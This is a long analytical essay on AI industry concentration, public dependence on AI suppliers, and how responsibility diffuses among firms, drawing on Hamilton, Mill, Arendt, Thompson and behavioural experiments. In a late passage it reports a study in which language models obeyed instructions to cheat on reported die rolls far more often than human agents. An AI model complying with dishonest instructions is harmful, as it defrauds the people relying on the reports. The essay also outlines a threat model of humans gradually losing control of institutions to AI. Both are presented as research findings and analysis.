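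Researchers have long disputed whether common ownership changes what firms do. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared American air routes and estimated that ticket prices were 3% to 7% higher because large investors held shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airlines and attributed the correlation to the market shares used in the index of common ownership, not to ownership itself. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereal and found that ordinary competition explained prices better than a model in which firms protected their shared owners. Critics also question the mechanism, since a fund manager with stakes in thousands of companies is unlikely to discuss individual fares with an airline. Defenders of the theory reply that such investors may simply not push managers to compete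 hard.

That objection to the mechanism is weaker in AI, because Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia deal with the developers constantly and know a lot about their plans. A cloud company with its own models can also weaken competition without controlling a rival. If it owns 10% of a rival but has no say in the rival's decisions, each dollar of profit it takes from that rival costs it ten cents. With two equal firms, this raises the adjusted index only from 5,000 to 5,250. OpenAI and Anthropic still appear to compete fiercely. The price cuts of 2023 and 2024 suggest this, but most of the overlapping investments came later. There is no good evidence yet that the overlaps have made either developer less willing to expose the other.

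The adjusted index also leaves out every tie other than ownership. Two developers with no shareholders in common could rent the same data centres from one cloud company and still count as two firms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that a variety of products can hide this kind of shared infrastructure. It's probably better to count the independent companies available for a particular purpose. With five developers, for example, there might be five independent opinions on a safety report, two independent places to run a hospital's software, and only one source of new chips. A government that can regulate that chip source also has some hold over all five developers, whether or not they cooperate.

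### How a public body comes to depend on its supplier

Suppose the benefits office employs 200 caseworkers when it first buys an AI screening tool. In the first year they check the tool's decisions and could go back to working without it. The office then redesigns its forms, records and deadlines around the tool. It doesn't replace caseworkers who leave, and after five years it has only 40, few of whom have ever decided a claim unaided. The office now depends on a tool it bought to save money, though nobody ever decided that it should.

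*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists data, working procedures, security processes and staff skills as the things that tie a customer to a provider. The cost of replacing them determines how badly a provider can behave before the customer leaves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public office would have to spend $60 million to go back to human caseworkers but only $8 million to move to another developer's model. A single firm could impose up to $60 million of higher prices, poor service or ignored complaints. If the firm had a rival, that limit would fall to about $8 million, as long as the rival didn't depend on it and wasn't behaving just as badly. This is a fairly general reason why even a closely linked group leaves a public buyer better placed than a monopolist would.

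Governments have so far mostly bought from several developers. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The federal purchasing agency also arranged for other agencies to use the main chatbots almost free, at $1 an agency for OpenAI's and Anthropic's and 47 cents for Google's. These prices can't cover the cost of the service, so the developers presumably expect agencies to pay much more once their work depends on it. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI companies seek steady public contracts, often with the military, prisons or police, to reduce the risk of their enormous investments.

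A dispute in February 2026 tested whether having several suppliers leaves a government free to drop one. Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department insisted on being able to use what it bought for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The department also moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

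The government could do this largely because other developers were ready to take over, and even then it allowed six months for the change. Rival suppliers therefore help a buyer impose consequences on a developer. Whether the public gains depends on how one views the restrictions. People who think they protected citizens will see a government using competition to remove a check on itself. Those who think elected governments should decide how armies use technology will see a contractor being held to account by the proper authority. A single firm would have had a much better chance of keeping its restrictions, but also of imposing worse ones.

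The conflict is sharper when the customer is also the regulator. If a government finds a serious fault in a model that its own tax office relies on, it may have to order the model's withdrawal, which could stop the tax office from working the next day. A bank regulator has a similar problem if most of the banks it supervises rely on that model. Officials can delay the order, allow exceptions or accept a promise of improvement. Each response might be reasonable, but a supplier that has seen such leniency a few times will expect it again.

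Independent experts can also come to depend on AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that cloud credits give universities access to tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but may steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. A government that wants an academic to assess its supplier could find that the obvious candidate does her research on that supplier's computers.

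### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that dependence could cause people to lose control of their institutions permanently, even if no company or AI system ever tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. They think we underestimate how much this need matters because we have never seen a society without it. Workers have received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state needs taxpayers, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, a government loses much less by neglecting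 its citizens.

Competition pushes companies and countries to rely less on people. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human planners falls behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they are less able to resist losing it in another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws that might have protected those workers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may still live comfortably but have little say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain basic necessities. They think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

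Their main evidence about states is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such governments tend to need less cooperation from the public and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But the evidence on oil is more mixed than the analogy requires. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on resources generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, because they supply little labour and no soldiers, yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well. One could reply that those governments still depend on everyone else's work, and there is no existing country in which we could observe what happens when a government doesn't.

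*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs an argument. Workers who lose their wages also stop being customers, which might cut off the revenue that pays for AI, and voters could restrict the technology while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this, arguing that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that states with powerful AI could make it harder for people to organise. Both replies are plausible, but they describe a political contest that people might win, especially if they start early.

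Competition creates the pressure to remove human oversight, so independent rivals might give in to it sooner than a linked group would. A single firm with no rival could keep oversight for longer, but it could also choose not to, and competition between countries would remain in either case. Accountability could be difficult because an enquiry after the event might find thousands of sensible decisions to automate something but no decision to disempower anyone. Hannah Arendt used the phrase "rule by nobody" for a version of this problem that long predates AI.

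### Why a few firms organise more easily than the public

The companies can gain political influence quickly by spending on elections. Leading the Future, an American political fund launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, preferably by the federal government instead of the states. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections.

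The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake tends to defeat a large one in which each person has little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five equal AI companies $500 million in total and benefit 300 million people by $1 billion, and a $20 million campaign would block it. Each company would save $100 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Each member of the public would gain $3.33 from the rule, too little to justify spending an afternoon defending it. The rule fails, although it is worth twice as much to the public as it costs the companies.

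Olson's reasoning is a good argument that a few firms can out-organise the public, but it doesn't show that five are worse than one. A single firm would save the full $500 million and pay the whole cost itself, with no other firms to argue with over shares. If rules affect the companies differently, five may do considerably less damage. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger AI safeguards and supports candidates whom Leading the Future opposes. Legislators therefore heard from well-funded, technically informed people on both sides, and a single firm would have been unlikely to fund both. This helps only where the companies disagree. If they all want cheaper electricity, faster permits for data centres and generous government contracts, nobody in the industry has a reason to fund the opposition.

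### What keeps a buyer independent

A public body can limit its dependence, but buying several models is not enough. Each of the three cloud companies in the FTC study sells access to a range of developers' models through its own platform. An agency that rents five models this way can easily replace any of the developers, but a dispute with the cloud company would cut off access to all five. Even when users can choose between models, they may favour one out of habit or because of cost. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, offers models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and others, yet The Next Web reports that a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's by default because it gave better value.

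The second supplier has to be ready to take over. For the benefits office, this might mean sending a fifth of its claims through another model on another cloud, keeping its records in a format both can read, and moving everything across for a week each year to find out what breaks. The office would also need enough caseworkers to notice when the two models disagree and decide which is right. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them. If they cost the office $2 million a year and kept the price of switching at $8 million instead of $60 million, they would save money even if a supplier behaved badly enough to make the office switch only once in twenty years. Rival bidders also give the office an alternative, provided that they can win, since a company that has lost three contracts to an incumbent with all the data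 may not bid for a fourth.

Publicly owned computing power is a further safeguard, mostly for testing and emergencies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and lets researchers examine models without renting from a company they may criticise. It is far too small to train a frontier model, since private projects use hundreds of thousands of chips. But it can run open-weight models, so a government could use such a model to keep essential services going if every commercial supplier became unacceptable. No developer could switch that service off, though it would be somewhat worse and the government would still need Nvidia for replacement chips.

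## Why some political theorists held that divided power hides who is to blame

A government that keeps a second supplier ready can drop a developer that behaves badly, if it can tell which one did. The classic argument that dividing power makes it harder to tell who is to blame comes from Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788). Hamilton was trying to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution, which gave executive power to a single president. Most American states at the time made their governors share executive power with a council, and many people thought that was safer.

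### Hamilton's argument for a single executive

Hamilton distinguished legal punishment from censure, the loss of public trust. He thought censure mattered more in an elected office, because officials deserve to lose the public's trust much more often than they deserve prosecution. The same is probably true of AI companies, since a careless release may break no law.

In his view, putting several people in charge makes both harder. They may accuse one another so skilfully that the public can't decide whom to believe, or agree to keep the facts vague. Even if they are all honest, so many people may have contributed in different ways that we can see there was mismanagement but can't tell who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands almost two centuries later.

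Hamilton's example was New York, where the governor shared power with a council only in appointing officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Hamilton doubted that many citizens would take the trouble to find out who was right. But he underrated what such a quarrel can reveal, because the governor and the council each had a reason to produce evidence against the other. A governor acting alone could have defended the same appointments with no insider to contradict him.

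Hamilton concluded that dividing power deprives the public of two protections. Censure weakens because it is spread across several people and because nobody is sure who deserves it. People also can't remove or punish an official whose misconduct they can't discover.

Dividing the blame has a different effect from obscuring it. In an invented example, a harmful shortcut would benefit an official by 30 units, public anger would harm him by 100, and there is a 50% chance that the public identifies him. He expects to lose 50, which is more than he would gain, so he doesn't take the shortcut. If five officials decide together and split both the gain and the anger equally, each gains 6 and expects to lose 10, so dividing the blame doesn't change the decision.

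The result does change if one of the five keeps the whole gain of 30 while the anger falls on all of them equally, because he still expects to lose only 10. An AI developer might be in this position if it releases an undertested model, keeps the revenue, and leaves the public distrustful of AI companies in general. Uncertainty about who is responsible can weaken deterrence even when everyone shares the gain. If the chance of identification falls to 25%, each of the five expects to lose 5 and gain 6, so taking the shortcut becomes worthwhile.

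### Why a few might be worse than either one or many

Supporters of councils relied on the maxim that power is safer in several hands than in one. Hamilton replied that people watch a lone office-holder more closely and suspect him more readily. He also argued that several people can combine their influence, so dividing power makes it safer only if the numbers are large enough "to render combination difficult". He thought the proposed councils, with six to twelve members, were too small. He pointed to Rome's decemvirs, a commission of ten who seized power together and were more dangerous than any one of them would have been alone.

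A simple model shows how a few people in power could be more dangerous than either one or many. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of going along with an abuse, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all n go along is 0.9ⁿ. If we measure the danger as that chance multiplied by the group's total influence, it depends on whether each new member adds influence or takes a share of the existing influence. The table includes 65 because the first House of Representatives was to have 65 members.

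| People in power | Chance that all go along | Danger if each adds 1 unit of influence | Danger if they share 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 65 | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In the third column, the danger peaks at nine or ten people and then almost disappears, as Hamilton claimed. He was picturing politicians who each brought their own reputation and followers to the council. The fourth column probably describes AI better, because a single firm would have taken over most of the customers, chips and money that five developers would otherwise share. On that assumption, five developers are safer than one, and closer watching would have to reduce the danger from a single firm by about a third to make it as safe as five.

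The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that each developer decides independently. If one investor or chip supplier can sway all five, the chance that they all go along could be close to 90% again, and the advantage of having five would mostly disappear.

### Boards, committees and bureaus

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1808, in letters on reforming the Scottish courts, that a board "is a screen". He went further than Hamilton by arguing that the screen hides good work as well as bad. If the public thinks of "the AI companies" as a single body, a developer that spends an extra six months on safety tests gets little credit for them, and so has less reason to run them.

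John Stuart Mill quoted Bentham's remark in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), but distinguished two ways of sharing responsibility. When an act needs several officials' consent, each is still responsible, like an accomplice in a crime, and a court can punish each one in full. Public disapproval affects each official less because they share it. When a board votes in private, nobody outside knows who supported the decision, and responsibility disappears.

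Mill's point about accomplices applies to the five officials who took the shortcut. If the law imposed the full penalty of 100 on each of them, a 25% chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of 25 for a gain of 6. Courts can therefore undo much of the harm from dividing blame if they can identify the participants. Mill recommended giving each executive task to one named person, who could consult advisers if their opinions were recorded.

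In *Congressional Government* (1885), Woodrow Wilson, a young political scientist who later became US president, extended the argument from a council to a whole system of government. He objected that Congress divided its work among dozens of committees. Several dealt with taxes and spending, so a voter unhappy with the country's finances had no single committee to blame. In an earlier essay, *Cabinet Government in the United States* (1879), he had complained that "irresponsible committees" ran the government in secret.

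Wilson preferred the British system, in which a cabinet of ministers openly leads the legislature and answers to it. A cabinet is also a group, so he can't have objected only to the number of people sharing power. Its members defend their decisions together and can lose office together, so voters don't need to find out which minister argued for what. AI developers don't share responsibility in this way, and nobody at Google has to resign because an OpenAI model failed.

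Wilson thought the principle held in business too. A merchant has to trust his chief clerk with enough power to ruin him, so that it is clear whom to punish when things go wrong. But the merchant can dismiss the clerk, a power that someone harmed by an AI company's product doesn't have over its chief executive.

Wilson's second thoughts are at least as relevant to a single firm. He wrote in a new preface that by 1900 power in the House had gathered around the Speaker and a five-member Committee on Rules, which the Speaker and two allies controlled. Because of this concentration, the country was beginning to know whom to hold responsible for a session's success or failure. Wilson was still dissatisfied, because these leaders settled matters privately instead of defending them in open debate. In *Constitutional Government in the United States* (1908), he looked to the presidency to make up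 for the failings of Congress.

Hannah Arendt took the argument furthest in *On Violence* (1970), where she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to give an account of itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask. She thought this helped explain why people turn to violence, since they have nobody to argue with or complain to.

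Hamilton thought that someone was responsible for a bad decision but that the public had trouble finding him, a problem that a determined investigator with access to the records could solve. Arendt allowed that there may be no one to find, in which case an investigation would not help. Her description is rather extreme, because most bureaucracies have heads who sometimes lose their jobs. It also applies as readily to a single organisation as to several. A dominant AI company with tens of thousands of employees and largely automated procedures might be a good example of rule by Nobody, so Arendt offers little support for the view that a single firm is easier to hold to account.

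### Whether voters punish governments less when responsibility is unclear

Political scientists have tested part of this argument by studying *economic voting*, voters' tendency to reward governments for a good economy and punish them for a bad one. If Hamilton was right, the economy should affect support for a government at elections less when several parties or institutions share control.

*A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (Powell and Whitten, 1993) examined 102 elections in 19 democracies. Earlier comparisons between countries had found that the economy affected votes only weakly and inconsistently. Powell and Whitten suspected this was because those comparisons mixed governments that clearly controlled policy with governments that didn't. They built an index of *clarity of responsibility*, based on such things as whether several parties governed together, whether the government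 lacked a majority, and whether its opponents controlled a second chamber. Growth and inflation had a larger effect on the governing parties' vote where responsibility was clearer.

Many later studies supported the general finding, but some of the index's original indicators have held up poorly. Royed, Borrelli and Leyden (2000), in *Is Clarity of Responsibility Important for Economic Voting?*, retested the finding with different measures and more recent elections. Larsen (2017), in the dissertation *Power Reveals*, lists their work among the studies suggesting that some of the indicators probably mattered little.

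*Clarity of responsibility* (Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci, 2013) used surveys from 27 European countries to separate the effect of formally dividing power between institutions from the effect of the government's own cohesion. Voters were better able to hold governments to account, for both the economy and public services, where the government was identifiable and cohesive. The formal division of power had no direct effect. This fits Wilson's preference for a cabinet better than Hamilton's for a single person, since the government's cohesion is what helped voters.

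Comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries with coalition governments differ from others in many ways. Larsen found a better test in a Danish reform that gave 14 mayors more power over services for the unemployed and left 84 other municipalities unchanged. The national government had chosen the 14 to be balanced in size and geography, so the reform was something like an experiment. In a survey of 1,522 voters at the 2009 local elections, satisfaction with these services influenced support for the mayor's party more in the 14 municipalities than elsewhere. There was no such difference for care of the elderly, which the reform didn't affect.

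If the reform had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about 4% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, and only 14 municipalities had the reform. The contrast with elderly care makes it more convincing. The result suggests that voters can follow, within a single election cycle, a change in who is responsible for a particular service.

These results are difficult to use in support of Hamilton because Larsen treats clarity of responsibility and power over outcomes as the same thing, and the Danish reform gave mayors more power. A minority government that has to let the opposition rewrite its budget is less responsible for the economy than a majority government would be, so voters who punish it less may be judging it fairly. Hamilton, however, complained that guilty officials escape because nobody can identify them. To test that, we would need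 cases in which an official's contribution stayed the same and only the public's ability to see it changed.

Clear responsibility doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict either. Larsen cites research by Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), who found that the results of local college football games affected how Americans voted on incumbents. He also examined 409 elections in 41 countries and found that the economy's effect on a government's vote weakened the longer it had been in office. If clarity were all that mattered, the effect should strengthen, because a government has had more time to shape the economy after eight years than after two. Larsen's explanation is that voters have largely made up their minds about a familiar government, so one more good or bad year changes little. A company that has dominated AI for a decade might likewise escape some of the blame for recent failures.

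*Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018) looked at presidential elections in 18 countries and found that institutions strongly affected economic voting, but that the usual European measure of clarity was a poor guide to it. If the measure needs rebuilding for other elected governments, we should be wary of applying its results to companies, which nobody elects.

### What survives when the argument moves to companies

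Hamilton was defending a president who would face an election every four years and whom Congress could impeach. He also wanted a large legislature, because he thought disagreement there encouraged careful deliberation and checked the majority's excesses. He wanted one person to hold one office within a system that otherwise divided power, and his co-author James Madison defended that division as a safeguard against tyranny. Hamilton's argument for a single president is therefore very different from an argument for a single firm that nothing outside it could stop.

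British law treated the king as unaccountable, so Hamilton thought it wise there to give him a council whose members could answer for their advice. Without one, nobody in the executive would have answered for anything. His preference for a single person in charge therefore depends on somebody being able to remove that person.

Heads of AI companies vary in how well they meet this condition. A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, but in most companies shareholders choose the board, not the people a product might harm. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. At OpenAI, it was clear that Sam Altman ran the company and that the board was entitled to dismiss him. The board did so in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

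Voters in the European Union (EU) have a similar difficulty. Hobolt and Tilley, in *While voters might blame the EU for policy failures*, argue that many voters hold the EU responsible for bad results but find it very hard to punish it in elections, partly because there is no clear EU government to vote out. People harmed by an AI company have even less direct influence over who runs it.

Hamilton's claim that people can hide behind one another applies better to AI developers, but only for decisions that they share. Five AI developers mostly make separate decisions, unlike the members of an executive council, who decide together. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, it is usually clear which company trained it. For harms like that, the linked group is more like five of Hamilton's single executives than one of his councils. His argument is stronger when several companies contribute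 to the same result, for instance if each cuts back its safety tests a little because the others have.

His claim that a lone holder of power is easier to watch is also partly right. A regulator with ten investigators could assign all ten to a single firm, but only two to each of five developers. The ten would know their firm much better, though they would have no other company's conduct to compare it with. The firm would also have its own committees and private meetings, and Bentham's screen might hide as much there as it does between companies.

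Mill's rule of one named person for each task can work with more than one firm. Five developers can each name the executive who decides whether to release a model, and each executive would be about as easy to blame as a single firm's chief executive. But the rule wouldn't help with a harm that results from all five decisions together, because each executive could truthfully say she had decided only for her own company.

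## How responsibility is lost among many contributors

An executive can truthfully say that she decided only for her own company and still share responsibility for what all five companies did. Thompson (1980) studied excuses like hers in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He agreed that the problem of many hands is real, but thought that the two usual responses to it distort the idea of responsibility and that individuals are responsible more often than their excuses suggest.

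### Why blaming the leader or the whole group fails

Blaming the person at the top is simple, but that person may have had little control over the mistake. Accepting blame can also do a leader surprisingly little harm. Thompson described a ritual in which an official announces that he accepts full responsibility, looks courageous, and ends the search for others involved. When the head of an AI company apologises for a faulty release, people may stop asking who ignored the failed test.

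Blaming the whole organisation has the opposite fault, because it treats the engineer who objected to the release the same as the manager who overruled her. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that punishing an organisation still hurts its individual members, and that particular officials have to carry out any reforms. He accepts fining organisations but objects to holding *only* organisations responsible.

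Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, which has two conditions. The person's act or failure to act must have been a cause of the result, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. We routinely apply these conditions to individuals, and Thompson shows how officials stretch them into excuses.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, where one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first official, it also excuses her replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, leaving aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the result, the result would not have happened without it. By this test, a developer that releases a dangerous model is a cause of the harm even if a rival would have released one a week later.

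Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake even if she didn't foresee that exact mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because she rewarded staff for finishing quickly. People who say they had no choice usually had choices they disliked. A developer might have to release something this year to keep its investors, but that doesn't explain why it skipped a test that would have taken two days.

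Describing the harm narrowly also helps to identify who is responsible. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that we may find nobody who caused all the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but we can often find the people who neglected the usual precautions at the well.

Investigators sometimes choose not to blame individuals. In its report, the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 instead blamed such things as a "failure of imagination", and one of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign an office without knowing who decided what in it.

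Thompson concedes that personal responsibility has limits. Even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm may be far greater than all their faults combined. This is a large concession, since the worst harms from AI might be of this kind. His remedy is to put named people in charge of finding and fixing an organisation's structural faults, which does more to prevent future disasters than to account for past ones.

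### Measuring each contribution

Thompson's conditions tell us whether someone was a cause, but not how much the result depended on them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure. A contributor's degree of responsibility is:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that contribution decisive. If someone was not a cause, the degree is 0.

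In an election won by 6 votes to 5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching sides. No other changes are needed, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, one switch doesn't change the result. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch could reverse it. So k is 5 and each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

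Suppose that safety testing across the industry collapses if at least three of five developers weaken their tests. If exactly three do so, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degree falls to 1/2 if four do and to 1/3 if all five do. A developer could therefore reduce its own degree of responsibility by persuading a rival to weaken its tests too.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejects results like this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes his example of several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. He holds each of them fully responsible, however many there are, because recruiting more people to push shouldn't make any of them less guilty. I think both views can be right, the first about how much the outcome depended on each person and Zimmerman's about guilt.

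 Chockler and Halpern make no claim about guilt, since their measure deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

The degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a whole either, because they add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 vote. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they do not behave like probabilities. A court that used them to divide compensation would sometimes collect several times the damage. Thompson likewise argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that one official can be more responsible than another without owing proportionately more compensation.

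Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If five companies supply parts of an AI system and one part is faulty, an investigator similarly doesn't know which company is responsible until she traces the part to its supplier. Unless good records let her do that, she can only spread the blame among the five.

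*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows what we would have to give up to design decisions so that exactly one participant is responsible. Under the paper's definition, someone is responsible for a result if, at some point, they could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. When the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

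Naumov and Tao prove that two participants can avoid this overlap in responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, who can secure any result alone. Three or more participants can avoid it only by, in effect, choosing one of them to decide alone. Suppose a developer can't release a model without an outside evaluator's approval. If a harmful model is released, both could have stopped it, and the only way to leave just one of them responsible is to remove the other's veto. The overlap is therefore a side effect of a useful safeguard. The proof covers people who decide in turn and know what the others have done, so it doesn't apply to secret ballots or to suppliers who know little about one another's work.

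### Cases in which nobody seems responsible

In a *responsibility void*, which is almost the reverse of that overlap, a group causes a harm for which no member is responsible. The usual example comes from a voting puzzle that Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose an AI company's release board has three members, and its rules allow a release only if a majority agrees with each of three statements.

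| | The model is poor at hacking | The safeguards work | Customers will monitor its use | So is release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release approved |

A three-member board can approve a release that every member thinks is unsafe, even when each of them answers honestly. List and Pettit would therefore hold the organisation itself responsible as well as its members. That is possible for a company, which has decision-making procedures and can change them, but it is much less useful for five linked companies with no common board.

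It's doubtful that the example is a void. Each statement passed by two votes to one, so each "yes" was decisive, and every member has a degree of responsibility of 1. They all caused the release, but none of them seems to be at fault. Critics reply that any member could have blocked the release by answering one question insincerely. In *The Problem of No Hands* (2022), Hein Duijf and Frederik van De Putte found that this procedure can't produce a void if insincere answers are allowed, although some other procedures can. Their proof rules out voids wherever extra support for a statement can never turn an approval into a rejection, which is true of most sensible approval rules.

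An honest member might also have said that she thought the release was unsafe. The case for a void is stronger if the three members work for different organisations, fill in separate forms and never see one another's answers. None of them then knows that the model is about to be released, so Thompson's excuse of ignorance may apply, unless they should have asked.

After *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees described a less extreme possibility, fragmentation, in which different members are responsible for different features of a result but nobody is responsible for all of it. This seems to describe most AI failures better.

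Each person may bear some responsibility for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Virginia Held's example of three passers-by who find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg and fail to agree on what to do. Held blames the group for not organising itself. The encyclopedia's entry instead places the blame on each of the three, since any of them could have taken the lead. Five developers with no common safety test are in roughly this position, because one company can't impose a test on the others but can propose one.

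### Whether people behave worse when they share the harm

Even if philosophers can show that a contributor is fully responsible, that does little good if contributors don't feel or act that way. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When one person decided, 26% took the selfish option. When two people decided and the selfish result required both to choose it, 65% chose it.

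Either of the two deciders could have guaranteed the fair result, so when both chose selfishly, each had a degree of responsibility of 1. They behaved as though sharing the decision had reduced their responsibility, and 65% of them chose selfishly. If the two chose independently, the selfish result would have occurred about 42% of the time (0.65²), compared with 26% for a single decider, so adding a veto made that result more likely. But if 65% of deciders still chose selfishly in larger groups, the selfish result would occur only 27% of the time with three deciders and 12% with five. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would, and only about twenty people made the decision in each version.

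Dana, Weber and Kuang also let some people choose whether to find out how their decision would affect the stranger. The information was free, but many chose not to look. Later experiments support this part of the study well. Linh Vu and colleagues pooled them in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) and found that 40% of participants avoided the information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. A company that doesn't ask how its supplier tested a model may be doing something similar.

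Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested delegation in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In groups of four, one person could give everybody 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a partner and 1 each to the other two. He could also let the partner choose. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the partner was given the choice and chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the partner. About 55% of people delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't, so avoiding blame was a major reason for delegating.

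Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman extended this result in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013). Delegating protected the first person from blame even when the partner could choose only between two unfair divisions. This suggests that the public might blame a deployer for an AI system's faults even if every model it could have bought had the same faults.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one person agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, mainly because they thought their own decision was unlikely to matter. The same effect appeared when the choice concerned a charity, and it grew when people repeated the experiment.

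Because one person's agreement is enough to cause the harm in that experiment, its rule is dangerous even if sharing responsibility doesn't change anyone's behaviour. If each person independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, all eight refuse only 0.4% of the time. AI resembles this experiment when one careless developer is enough to cause the harm, and adding developers then makes the harm more likely. If any developer could prevent the harm, AI is closer to the two-person choice over money, and adding developers may help.

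Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies of delegation to machines, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). In some of them, people earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting them. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could get the machine to cheat without telling it to, and no more than 16% were honest.

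When instructed to cheat fully, the language models also complied more often than human agents, in 58% to 98% of cases compared with roughly 25% to 40%. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about vague goals is less likely to become outdated because it concerns people.

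All these experiments study how individuals behave, usually with small stakes. None compares one company with five. People in a company of several thousand employees can already share decisions, delegate them and avoid asking questions, so the results apply as much to a single firm as to a linked group.

### One harm along an AI supply chain

These excuses can combine in the case of the benefits office's screening tool. The tool might wrongly refuse seasonal workers because its model learned from old records in which caseworkers had treated irregular earnings as a sign of fraud.

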